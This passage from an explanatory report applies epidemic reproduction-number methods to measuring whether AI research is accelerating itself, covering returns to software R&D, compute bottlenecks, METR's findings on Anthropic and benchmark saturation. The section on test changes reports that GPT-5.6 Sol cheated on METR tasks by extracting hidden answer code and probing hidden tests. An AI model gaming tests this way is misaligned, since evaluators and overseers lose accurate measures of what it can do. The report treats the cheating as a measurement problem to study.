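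The researchers believe the gain per point has been rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon. Two of them describe the calibration in the note for METR as "very loose" and a first draft. It is better evidence about which quantities to measure than about how close AI research is to the threshold.

Even feedback above the threshold may not last. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each of which uses half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI reduced that process's computing needs to zero, training efficiency would only double, and further progress would depend on the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts like this because AI probably helps most where results are easy to check. AI could also become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other work, in which case AI research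 might accelerate without much effect on the economy.

Conversely, even if the software loop is below one, other loops could raise the total above one. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI better still. In the paper's extended condition, the strengths of the software and economic loops add up, so a software loop of 0.6 and economic loops of 0.5 give a total of 1.1. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives such a condition for any number of research sectors that help each other. In its simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of research in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their calibration, partly because they expect the larger ones to work more slowly.

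### The time it takes to go round the loop

In Jones's equation with fully automated research, software efficiency becomes infinite at a finite date if λ/β is above one. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to actually happen. He argues that the infinity arises because the equation treats feedback as instantaneous. Real improvements take time to find, test and build into a new system before they can speed up research. Ord calls the time one cycle of this feedback takes the generation time, a term from fields such as epidemiology.

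Suppose A starts at 1 and each trip round the loop adds A². If a trip takes six months, A reaches 2 after six months, 6 after a year, 42 after 18 months and 1,806 after two years. If A instead grows continuously at a rate of A² per six months, it becomes infinite after six months. With a fixed generation time, A grows much faster than exponentially but never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of trips can happen before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

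For growth to reach infinity by a certain date, the feedback loop must complete infinitely many cycles before then. This is possible in theory if the cycles get shorter quickly enough. If the first takes two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, infinitely many fit into four years. But cycles of a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on don't shrink fast enough, because their sum grows without limit. Ord proves that growth reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if the generation times, which are the lengths of the cycles, have a finite sum and the improvements have an infinite sum. The improvements can even get smaller from one cycle to the next, as long as their sum has no limit.

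Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink towards zero. Changing the software around a model may take only seconds, but better pretraining takes months, and a new technology for making chips can take decades. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system and would probably soon run out of improvements. If the generation time falls to a minimum and each cycle of the loop then improves AI by the same percentage, growth accelerates for a while and then settles into a faster exponential.

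In an epidemic, isolation can shorten the generation interval, but a rise in infections alone doesn't. In AI research, progress itself can shorten the loop, because faster training is one of the improvements researchers are trying to make. An elasticity above one, measured over a few years, therefore can't show how explosive growth will become, because that depends on how much further the loop can shorten. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times.

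### Slower growth is still growth

An epidemic with R below one shrinks and eventually dies out. AI research with λ/β below one keeps producing better AI, but each doubling takes longer than the last. The two thresholds therefore separate different things:

| Value | Epidemic (R) | Automated AI research with fixed computing power (λ/β) |
|---|---|---|
| Below one | Infections fall | Efficiency rises at a slowing rate |
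| Exactly one | Infections stay level | Efficiency rises at a steady rate |
| Above one | Infections rise | Efficiency rises at an accelerating rate |

If R stays at 1.2 and the generation interval doesn't change, infections grow exponentially, which corresponds to a λ/β of exactly one. For an epidemic to behave like AI research above that threshold, each new infection would have to make the disease spread faster. Infections usually slow the spread instead, because people become immune.

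Progress below the AI threshold can be very fast. Forethought considers a case in which λ/β is 0.7 and software capacity first doubles in one month. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the one before, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. After about 300 days, the software is around 30 times better than at the start. Forethought estimates very roughly that the best AI systems were already improving at a similar yearly rate, but that estimate includes gains from better hardware and higher spending.

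Growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and computing power, can also keep AI progress fast indefinitely, much as infected travellers can keep an epidemic going when R is below one. If the elasticities stay constant, feedback multiplies the long-run growth of software efficiency from these inputs by 1/(1 − R_AI). Growth is twice as fast when R_AI is 0.5 and five times as fast when R_AI is 0.8. At the value implied by Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, growth would eventually be more than twice as fast as without feedback.

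Burtsev finds a smaller but lasting effect in a simulation where R_AI never exceeds about 0.18. Feedback still shortens the time to artificial general intelligence from 24 years to 21, and to superintelligence from 96 years to 74. Rapid progress alone therefore doesn't show that R_AI is above one, and progress that isn't visibly accelerating doesn't show that it is below one, since a lead that grows only slightly in each generation is hard to notice at first.

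For some of the dangers, the speed of progress may matter more than the threshold. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the growth curve, a decade of progress would happen every year. Safety research and society's ability to respond might not speed up as much.

The choice of scale matters more for AI progress than for an epidemic. Rising infections rise whether one plots the counts or their logarithms, but whether progress is accelerating can depend on the scale. If an AI system gains ten points a year on a capability index, its progress is steady on the index but exponential if capability is defined as the exponential of the index, as in Cunningham and colleagues' paper. Their feedback condition is the same on either scale because it is defined by the acceleration of software efficiency rather than of capability. But efficiency has a natural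 unit only for tasks that older software could already do. Forethought counts a new capability as a doubling of software if it adds as much to AI's output as a doubling of efficiency would, and someone has to judge when it does.

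## Applying the epidemic corrections to data on AI progress

To estimate λ/β, the returns to research, researchers need records of how much work went into one kind of software over time and how much more efficient that software became. Few fields have good records of both.

### Estimates from past research

Stockfish, an open-source chess program, has the best records. Its developers log the tests they run on proposed changes and estimate how much each update improves its play. In Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho use the number of tests as the research input and convert the gains in playing strength into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. They estimate λ/β at about 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which is only slightly more than one standard error below 1.

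For four other fields, they had only an average rate of improvement over several years and the number of people publishing. They started from a vague prior and updated it on that single data point. *Estimating Idea Production*, the paper behind the post, gives the intervals, and Forethought lists the central estimates. The chess interval below follows from the standard error:

| Field | Research input | Central estimate of λ/β | 90% interval |
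|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | 0.58 to 1.08 |
| Computer vision | Publishing authors | 1.4 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Publishing authors | 1.6 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold) | Publishing authors | 3.5 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | Publishing authors | 1.1 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

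Of the five intervals, only the one for SAT solvers excludes 1, although the post calls none of the results statistically significant. Erdil and his colleagues put most weight on chess because it has the best data. For comparison, estimates for the whole American economy are around 0.25 to 0.32.

The estimates for these fields also measure different kinds of efficiency. The vision estimate measures how much computing power training takes, and the reinforcement learning estimate measures how much data a system needs to learn. The feedback loop in the last section depends on a third kind, which is how much computing power it takes to run a trained AI researcher.

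A simpler method is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. The result equals λ/β in Jones's equation only if efficiency has been growing at a steady rate. *Estimating Idea Production* finds that this method overestimates the returns for chess, probably by a lot. Forethought uses it for algorithms in general, where efficiency improved by 28% a year while the number of programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%. This gives a λ/β of 4, an estimate Forethought treats with great caution.

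Forethought's overall estimate of λ/β is 1 to 4, which is higher than most of the central estimates in the table because it includes gains that they leave out. Techniques applied after training could raise λ/β by a factor of up to two, and so could new capabilities. Forethought then lowers the range to 0.5 to 2 for a world where computing power stays fixed. It made both adjustments by judgement rather than by fitting a model.

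### Researchers and computing power

Forethought lowers its range because AI research needs both researchers and computing power for experiments. If automation multiplies researchers but not chips, progress depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, ε. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, firms that minimise their costs use ε% more compute per employee.

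Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive when fully automated research would keep accelerating with fixed computing power. In the notation of the last section, their conditions are:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for accelerating growth |
|---|---|
| ε above 1 (substitutes) | λ/β > 1 |
| ε exactly 1 | (1 − γ) × λ/β > 1 |
| ε below 1 (complements) | β < 0, meaning that ideas get easier to find |

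In the middle case, γ is compute's share of research spending. If that share is two thirds, λ/β has to be above three. In the previous table, only SAT solvers have a central estimate that high. In the last case, progress would also have to accelerate if the number of human researchers stayed constant, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

The estimate of ε uses 27 firm-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies' spending shifted towards compute. The first specification therefore gives an ε of 2.58, which makes compute and researchers substitutes. With that ε, if the relative price of compute halves, a company uses six times as much compute per employee, and its spending on compute triples relative to wages. If ε were zero, compute per employee wouldn't change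 and relative spending would halve.

The second specification counts experiments instead of raw compute, and assumes that a useful experiment has to be close in size to the largest current models. These models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation got cheaper. Spending still shifted towards experiments, which suggests that researchers couldn't do without them. The estimate of ε is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so experiments and researchers are strong complements.

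Random error doesn't explain the disagreement. With Whitfill and Wu's wider standard errors, which allow for errors in the data, the 95% intervals are 1.3 to 3.9 and −0.9 to 0.7, so the first is entirely above 1 and the second entirely below it. As with the German estimates of R, a choice made before the calculation affects the result more than the uncertainty included in the intervals.

The data don't help much in choosing between the two specifications. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu apply that ratio to every company and year. The number of near-frontier experiments a company can run is the ratio of research compute to training compute, so it is fixed in these data. The second specification is meant to show how companies respond when experiments become more expensive, but the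 data can't show any change in the number of experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. The first specification has better data, but if it were correctly specified, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't have changed the result.

The underlying question is how large an experiment has to be. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. More efficient software also reduces the computing power needed for an experiment of a given size, so fixed hardware can run more experiments. In the second specification this doesn't help, because the largest models become more demanding as fast as software becomes more efficient. Extrapolating from small experiments doesn't change the condition either, unless AI keeps getting better at extrapolating.

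All these estimates are retrospective. Except for chess, they use annual data or averages over several years, and treat the parameters as constant. Whitfill and Wu also assume that AI did no research work before 2025, so their data end before the feedback they are trying to predict properly begins.

### The corrections side by side

The closest thing to a real-time estimate comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR puts the speed-up between 1.3 and 3 after allowing for other sources of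 error.

This estimate measures how much faster capabilities are improving. R_AI depends on something else: how much the next improvement will add to research productivity. But the data behind the two have similar problems, and most of these resemble problems with case counts:

| Epidemic data | Counterpart in AI research | Does the correction carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting delay | Time between a model's first internal use and its public evaluation | Yes, if companies disclose the dates |
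| Right truncation | Recent or withheld models without a public score | Partly, because the number of missing models doesn't show how good they are |
| Changed testing | Saturated benchmarks, new tasks and new scoring rules | Yes, and old models can often take the new test |
| Imported cases | Progress due to more chips, more staff and other laboratories' ideas | In principle, with companies' data on their inputs |
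| Generation interval | Time before an improvement speeds up further research | The formulas do, but they need a measured interval |
| Dated list of infections | Dated list of improvements and of what led to each | No |

### Models nobody outside has scored

A model can speed up research as soon as the company's own staff start using it, so dating its effect from its release puts the effect too late. The METR report lists three unreleased Anthropic models, whose training ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October 2026. The oldest had been finished for more than three months when the report came out on 5 November.

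Evaluation needn't add much to this delay. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 over ten business days before its release and published a summary on release day. Most of the delay is the company's decision, which makes it harder to correct for than a reporting delay in an epidemic. The time a laboratory takes to process a sample has little to do with how many people the patient infects, but an AI company may hold back a model because it is unusually capable. Shifting every model by an average delay could therefore misplace the most important ones. There are few enough models that companies could publish the date when their researchers started using each one, which would make deconvolution unnecessary.

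Leaving out unreleased models also makes recent progress look slower. The documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 had given a speed-up of 1.7. According to Infobae, METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post by thezvi, argues that someone who saw only the public models could explain their scores by a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models make that explanation less plausible. Still, the increase from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with the interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

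For public models, one could build a reporting triangle from release dates and evaluation dates. Here is an invented one:

| Quarter of release | Scored within 3 months | Scored within 6 months | Scored within 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Second | 5 | 10 | |
| Third | 5 | | |

The chain ladder works as it does for cases. Between three and six months, the total for the first two quarters doubled from 9 to 18. Between six and nine months, the total for the first quarter grew by a factor of 1.25. The third quarter has 5 models so far, so it should end up with 5 × 2 × 1.25, or about 12, of which seven are still missing.

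For an epidemic, this would be enough, because one missing case counts as much as another. But the pace of AI progress depends mainly on the best models. If the best model of the third quarter is among the seven, multiplying the number of scored models by 2.5 does not estimate that model's score. A triangle based on release dates also leaves out models that are never released. Including them requires the dates when training ended. METR obtained these dates for Anthropic, and its list includes an unreleased model from 2022.

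### When the test changes

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length means how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the original chart showed this length doubling every four months. That rate makes it possible to express errors of measurement in months of progress:

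| Source of the difference | Time horizon | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|
| New task suite, Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 or 5.3 hours | about half a month |
| METR's correction of March 2026 | up to 20% lower | up to 1.3 months |
| Uncertainty interval, Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 to 66 hours | 15 months |
| Treatment of cheating, GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 to over 270 hours | more than 18 months |

The first value for Opus 4.5 is from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, and the second is from Time Horizon 1.1, METR's revised suite of January 2026. The March correction later lowered the values for recent models. These two revisions are small compared with a year of progress, and the series can stay consistent if METR applies them to every model.

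The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide because the test had too few hard tasks. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that a test can bracket a model's ability only if it includes tasks the model fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could hardly set an upper limit. METR's central estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, released two months earlier. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact.

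Once models saturate a test, their scores level off even if the models keep improving, just as confirmed cases level off at the laboratory that can confirm at most 500 a day. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research. Models had a success rate of roughly 20% in 2024 and saturated the benchmark fifteen months later.

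Cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised a different problem. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same tools. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate answers with code designed to reveal the hidden tests. Counting such attempts as failures gives a shorter time horizon than counting them as successes. The estimate was 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR considers none of these values reliable. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks are for 16 hours or more, so the higher values would have been doubtful even without cheating.

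If METR counted cheating as success and each generation of models cheated more, measured progress would combine better problem-solving with more cheating, much as reported cases combine infections with detection. Scoring every model by the same rule would not separate the two. METR also believes that prompt wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate can change even if the model doesn't.

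AI researchers have an advantage over epidemiologists because a company that has kept an old model can run it on a new test, whereas nobody can go back and test last spring's population under this spring's rules. If several models have been run on both the old and new test suites, an analyst can link the two series. This is particularly useful now because *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, the November update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

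Even after rerunning old models, researchers must still choose which tasks to count. In one of the new tests, models designed AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Progress on coding and mathematics has been faster, partly because a computer can check the answers during training. An index of checkable tasks may therefore overstate how fast AI is getting better at research, as METR warns about its own estimate for Anthropic. Choosing tasks is like choosing between case counts and hospital admissions, except that cases and admissions come from the same infections.

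### Growth from outside the loop

Companies keep adding chips and staff, which would improve AI even without feedback, much as infected travellers add cases to a region where R is below one.

Suppose that each year, at steady rates, the number of researchers in a field grows by 50%, computing power triples and software efficiency doubles. If researchers are the only input counted, λ/β is ln(2)/ln(1.5), or 1.7. If compute has a weight of two thirds and researchers one third, the combined input grows by a factor of about 2.4 a year, and λ/β is 0.8. With an elasticity of substitution of one, holding compute fixed would reduce λ/β to a third of that, or 0.27. Leaving compute out of the measured input therefore turns a value far below the threshold into one far above it.

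The vision estimate, which counts only authors, has this weakness. Erdil and his colleagues note that hardware and software have historically improved at similarly rapid rates, possibly because better hardware let researchers try more complex algorithms.

METR is confident that Anthropic's acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute, and estimates very roughly that AI caused 80% of it. If that estimate is right, AI accounts for 0.72 of the increase from 1 to 1.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. Steady growth in compute can still be responsible for much of the progress, even if it doesn't explain why progress sped up. The size of the speed-up also depends on the starting rate, and METR warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 10% higher than the rate in those years, the total speed-up from all causes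 would be 1.7 instead of 1.9.

A single large investment can distort an estimate of feedback in AI research, much as a planeload of infected travellers can distort an estimate of local transmission. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that one striking benchmark result might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that the company can't sustain. An analyst could check this by comparing each model's results with those predicted from its training compute, but companies often keep their compute figures secret.

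Ideas from other laboratories are even closer to imported cases. An estimate of a company's own feedback should exclude the direct gain from copying a competitor's method. But if the copied method makes the company's AI a better researcher, the later improvements count as the company's own, just as infected travellers count towards Λ after they arrive. An estimate for the whole industry needs no correction for copying between laboratories, because that copying is part of the feedback.

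### The length of a development cycle

The feedback delay τ is the counterpart of the generation interval. Burtsev assumes values for it rather than measuring it. He uses half a year, which he calls plausible, in his main scenarios, and values from 0.3 years to one year when he compares groups of laboratories.

If a lead grows steadily at rate k, his equation gives

R_AI = (1 + k/(vσ)) × exp(kτ),

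where 1/(vσ) is the average time a lead would last without feedback. Suppose that time is one year and k is 0.2 per year. R_AI is then 1.27 with a delay of 0.3 years, 1.33 with half a year and 1.47 with a full year. As in an epidemic, a wrong interval changes the distance from one but doesn't move the estimate to the other side. An error in τ is therefore tolerable if the only question is whether R_AI is above one.

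Because k is the growth rate of a lead rather than of capability, measuring it requires knowing how capable the laboratory's models would be without the initial improvement. Epidemiologists don't face this problem because they can apply the formula to the growth of the epidemic itself.

The dates in the METR report show Anthropic finishing a model every month or two, but that interval isn't a reliable measure of τ. The July model may have contributed nothing to the next one, whose training could have started before July. The gap between successive cases in a town has the same limitation, because the first patient may not have infected the second. To measure τ, a company would have to track a particular improvement from the day it worked until researchers were using a model that contained it.

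The delay τ can also shrink as software improves. In an example from Forethought, a company whose training run takes two months becomes 30 times more efficient at training. It could use a factor of three to shorten the run to about three weeks and the remaining factor of ten to train a larger model. Estimates that hold τ fixed would then be wrong, as estimates of R are when they hold the generation interval fixed even though isolation has shortened it.

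### Anthropic's automation index

Benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI research, so Anthropic argues that direct evidence has to come from inside companies. In September 2026 it published the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works without a human in the loop). At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" the work at this level.

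The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher, which means that AI at least collaborates and can do large parts of a task under close direction. None of the work was at AL5.

Anthropic's own models rated the work, using Slack messages and other internal records. If Anthropic switched to a newer rating model between February and August, the switch could account for part of the rise, just as new testing rules can raise case counts. At least 64% of the work was at AL3 in August. If the rater put one in ten of those tasks a level too high, about six of the 26 percentage points would be errors. The February figure of 1% is some evidence that such errors are uncommon, provided that the same model did the rating then and there was already plenty of AL3 work to misjudge.

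Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. It would help to have each new rating model, along with people outside the company, rate the same fixed sample of old records. Any change in the ratings would show how much the rater had changed. For comparisons between companies, Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* proposes a common list of research tasks.

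Even with a perfect rater, the index would measure how people divide up the work, not research productivity. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be 1.35 times as fast. The gain could be larger if AI also speeds up the other 74%, or smaller if the tasks it leads are ones the company would otherwise have skipped. The index is therefore closer to a count of tests than of infections. We can't estimate R_AI from it alone, but it would be useful in a model that also includes data on inputs and results.

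Staff surveys come closer to measuring productivity, but they are hard to trust. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees with access to the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR considered this very weak evidence. People put little effort into their answers, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

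*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking several measures together, including the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than labour. That share comes from financial accounts, not opinions, but it could rise simply because chips got more expensive, so it should be interpreted as carefully as test positivity.

### Improvements without known parents

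The renewal equation works without knowing who infected whom, because every case that wasn't imported must come from an earlier case in the region. AI improvements don't have to come from earlier ones, since a new training method may come from an engineer who never used AI, from Claude, or from an engineer working with Claude. Dividing the number of improvements this month by a weighted number of past improvements would not give a reproduction number, even with perfect data, because the count would include improvements people would have made without AI. To estimate one, someone would have to trace each improvement to its sources or find another way to measure what AI added.

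The closest thing to such a list is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition in which volunteers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 documented steps have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two since May 2024. Because the task stays the same, the steps are comparable, and their effects can be measured in seconds. METR estimates that people need about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain, and the two contributors it interviewed had spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

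METR then let six AI models try to improve on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, were random noise. In this setting, we can tell which improvements came from AI and how large they were. But the feedback loop is open, because a small model that trains in under two minutes doesn't help GPT-5.5 find the next improvement. The list therefore can't show how many further improvements each one causes.

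Inside a company the loop is closed, but each improvement's parents are harder to identify. According to METR, Anthropic's researchers mainly use AI as an assistant. Suppose an improvement required both an engineer's idea and 200 experiments that Claude ran in a weekend. Because both were necessary, either could be given full credit. Splitting the credit equally would be a convention, and the resulting R_AI would depend on it.

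Outsiders can't do this tracing. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He promised a report with the company's own analysis in the following weeks. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the available evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

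A company could avoid the question of parents by running an experiment. It could give a new model to half of its research teams, chosen at random, leave the others with the previous model for a few months, and compare what the two groups achieve. The difference would estimate how much a given improvement in AI raises research productivity, without anyone having to assign credit. However, the company would have to keep teams from sharing results and withhold its best research tool from half of its researchers while its competitors used theirs.

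## How long an AI crossing would take to show

When R rises above one, infections start to rise, and for COVID-19 this takes about three weeks to detect. AI systems keep improving whether they are above or below their threshold, so an analyst has to detect a change in the pace of progress, which takes much more data than detecting progress itself.

### Pace and acceleration

Suppose an analyst has n evenly spaced index scores over T years, and each score has an independent random error with standard deviation s. The standard errors are roughly

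pace: s × √(12/n) / T

acceleration: s × √(720/n) / T².

The pace is essentially the difference between late and early scores, divided by the time between them. Acceleration is the difference between a late pace and an early one, again divided by the time between them. Each of those two paces is estimated from only part of the data, so the errors in acceleration are much larger than the errors in the overall pace.

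In an invented example, an index gets eight scores a year, each with an error of 1.5 points, and rises by 15 points a year. This pace is two standard errors from zero after about 0.4 years, although the formula is rough with only three scores. If the pace also increases by 5 points a year every year, that acceleration takes two years to reach two standard errors. Even then, the analyst has only about an even chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level.

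| Yearly rise in the pace (points a year) | Years until it reaches two standard errors | Total rise in the pace by then (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.6 | 7 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 15 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 23 |

A stronger acceleration becomes detectable sooner, but the pace of progress has changed more by then. Extra tests help only a little, since having four times as many scores shortens the wait from two years to a year and a half.

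The error of 1.5 points is fairly realistic. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro an index score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, which implies an error of about 1.5 to 2 points. But real errors are not independent, because two models from the same company may do unusually well on the same benchmarks. If each pair of successive scores shared one error, eight scores would provide only as much information as four independent ones, and the waits would grow to roughly 0.5 years for the pace and 2.3 years for the acceleration.

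A sudden jump is easier to detect than a gradual rise. If the pace doubles overnight from 15 to 30 points a year, an analyst who knows the old pace and the date of the change can detect it with 0.4 years of new scores, but analysts usually know neither.

### A slow start

Feedback just above the threshold causes only a slight acceleration at first. In Burtsev's model, a laboratory's lead grows at a rate k that satisfies

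k = vσ × R_AI × exp(−kτ) − vσ,

where v is the pace of progress, σ the rate at which research gets harder and τ the delay before an improvement speeds up research. When k is small, exp(−kτ) is close to 1 − kτ. Solving for k then gives Burtsev's onset rate:

k = vσ(R_AI − 1) / (1 + vσR_AIτ).

If vσ is 1 per year, τ is half a year and R_AI is 1.2, a lead grows at a rate of 0.2/1.6, or 0.125 a year, and doubles in about five and a half years. A lead of 2 index points would grow to 2.6 points in two years, a change well within the error of a single score.

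If outside inputs are steady, the pace of progress in this model grows at the same rate as a lead does, so a pace of 15 points a year would rise by about 1.9 points in the first year. Given the errors in the invented example, an acceleration of that size would take about three years to reach two standard errors. By then the pace would be about 50% higher, because the acceleration itself grows.

More money and researchers increase v and make the feedback show sooner, but Burtsev shows that k cannot exceed ln(R_AI)/τ, however fast the research. In the example this limit is 0.36 a year, so the lead would take at least 1.9 years to double. Only a shorter delay (τ) or stronger feedback (R_AI) could raise the limit. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured vσ or τ.

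### Acceleration without feedback

Whether progress accelerates can also depend on how an index is built. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α the steepness of the curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit better scores 73%. A computer finds the values that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test.

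Multiplying every capability and difficulty by the same number, and adjusting α to match, fits the data equally well. So does adding a constant to all of them. Neither change can create acceleration, because a straight line stays straight. But the S-shaped curve is also an assumption, and a different curve could stretch one part of the scale more than another. Here is an invented index that rises steadily, along with two other scales that rank the models in the same order:

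| Year | Index | Index squared | Logarithm of the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 4.61 |
| 2 | 115 | 13,225 | 4.75 |
| 3 | 130 | 16,900 | 4.87 |
| 4 | 145 | 21,025 | 4.98 |
| Progress | steady | accelerating | slowing |

Acceleration in an index can be evidence of feedback only if each point always represents the same percentage gain in software efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues assume the Epoch index has this property. If a point represents a larger gain at the top of the scale than at the bottom, software progress could be accelerating while the index rises in a straight line.

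Faster growth in computing power can also cause real acceleration without any feedback from AI. At 4.5 index points per doubling, tripling training compute every year adds a steady 7 points a year to the index. If companies switch to multiplying it by five each year, the contribution rises to more than 10 points, so the index rises 3 points a year faster even if AI does no research.

### The acceleration of 2024

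According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. METR's time horizon also started growing faster in 2024.

With the errors from the invented example, an increase in pace of 7 points a year would take about eight months to reach two standard errors, if the analyst knew the old pace and the date of the change. The estimated break in April 2024 was hard to see at the time. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to the data up to September 2024, five months after the break, and found that it slightly underestimated the following year's progress. Their paper appeared in December 2025.

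Ho and colleagues also tested how quickly their method could detect an acceleration. They simulated benchmark scores in which the pace of progress suddenly doubled, fitted two straight lines with an unknown breakpoint, and raised an alarm if the second line was steep enough compared with the first. With moderate noise, the method detected the acceleration in two to three months. But when there was no acceleration, it raised an alarm 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% in some settings. If one period in ten contained a real acceleration and the method never missed one, fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend using such alarms only as a reason to investigate further.

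In the real data, the second line was 1.95 times as steep as the first, just short of the twofold increase they were looking for. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared how well several kinds of curve predicted four measures of progress. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and two separate straight lines predicted those three best.

That shape suggests a single change in how companies train models. Strong feedback would keep raising the pace. Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, and to more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The estimated break came several months before reasoning models became common, so either the date is slightly wrong or something else contributed.

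The timing also makes AI feedback an unlikely cause. Popst argues in a comment on the AI Alignment Forum that the index sped up at least 18 months before AI coding tools gave researchers much help. He thinks the acceleration could be temporary, because companies were rapidly expanding expensive training methods from a very low base. For example, if a company spends 1% as much on reinforcement learning as on initial training, and this percentage grows tenfold every year, it will spend equal amounts on both after two years. Spending on reinforcement learning can't keep growing that much faster than the rest of the budget, so its contribution to the acceleration has to fade.

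The 2024 case therefore shows that progress can almost double in speed with little or no help from AI, so a similar speedup isn't enough to show that feedback has become strong.

### Measuring the feedback more directly

Other measurements can separate AI's contribution from other causes, but most of them cover only part of the feedback loop:

| Measurement | What it can identify | How soon |
|---|---|---|
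| Randomised uplift trial | The effect of AI on how long a task takes | Weeks to months |
| Experiments at fixed compute | Software progress without additional computing power | Months for the pace, longer for acceleration |
| Data on successive development cycles | How much one improvement contributes to the next | Several cycles, probably years |
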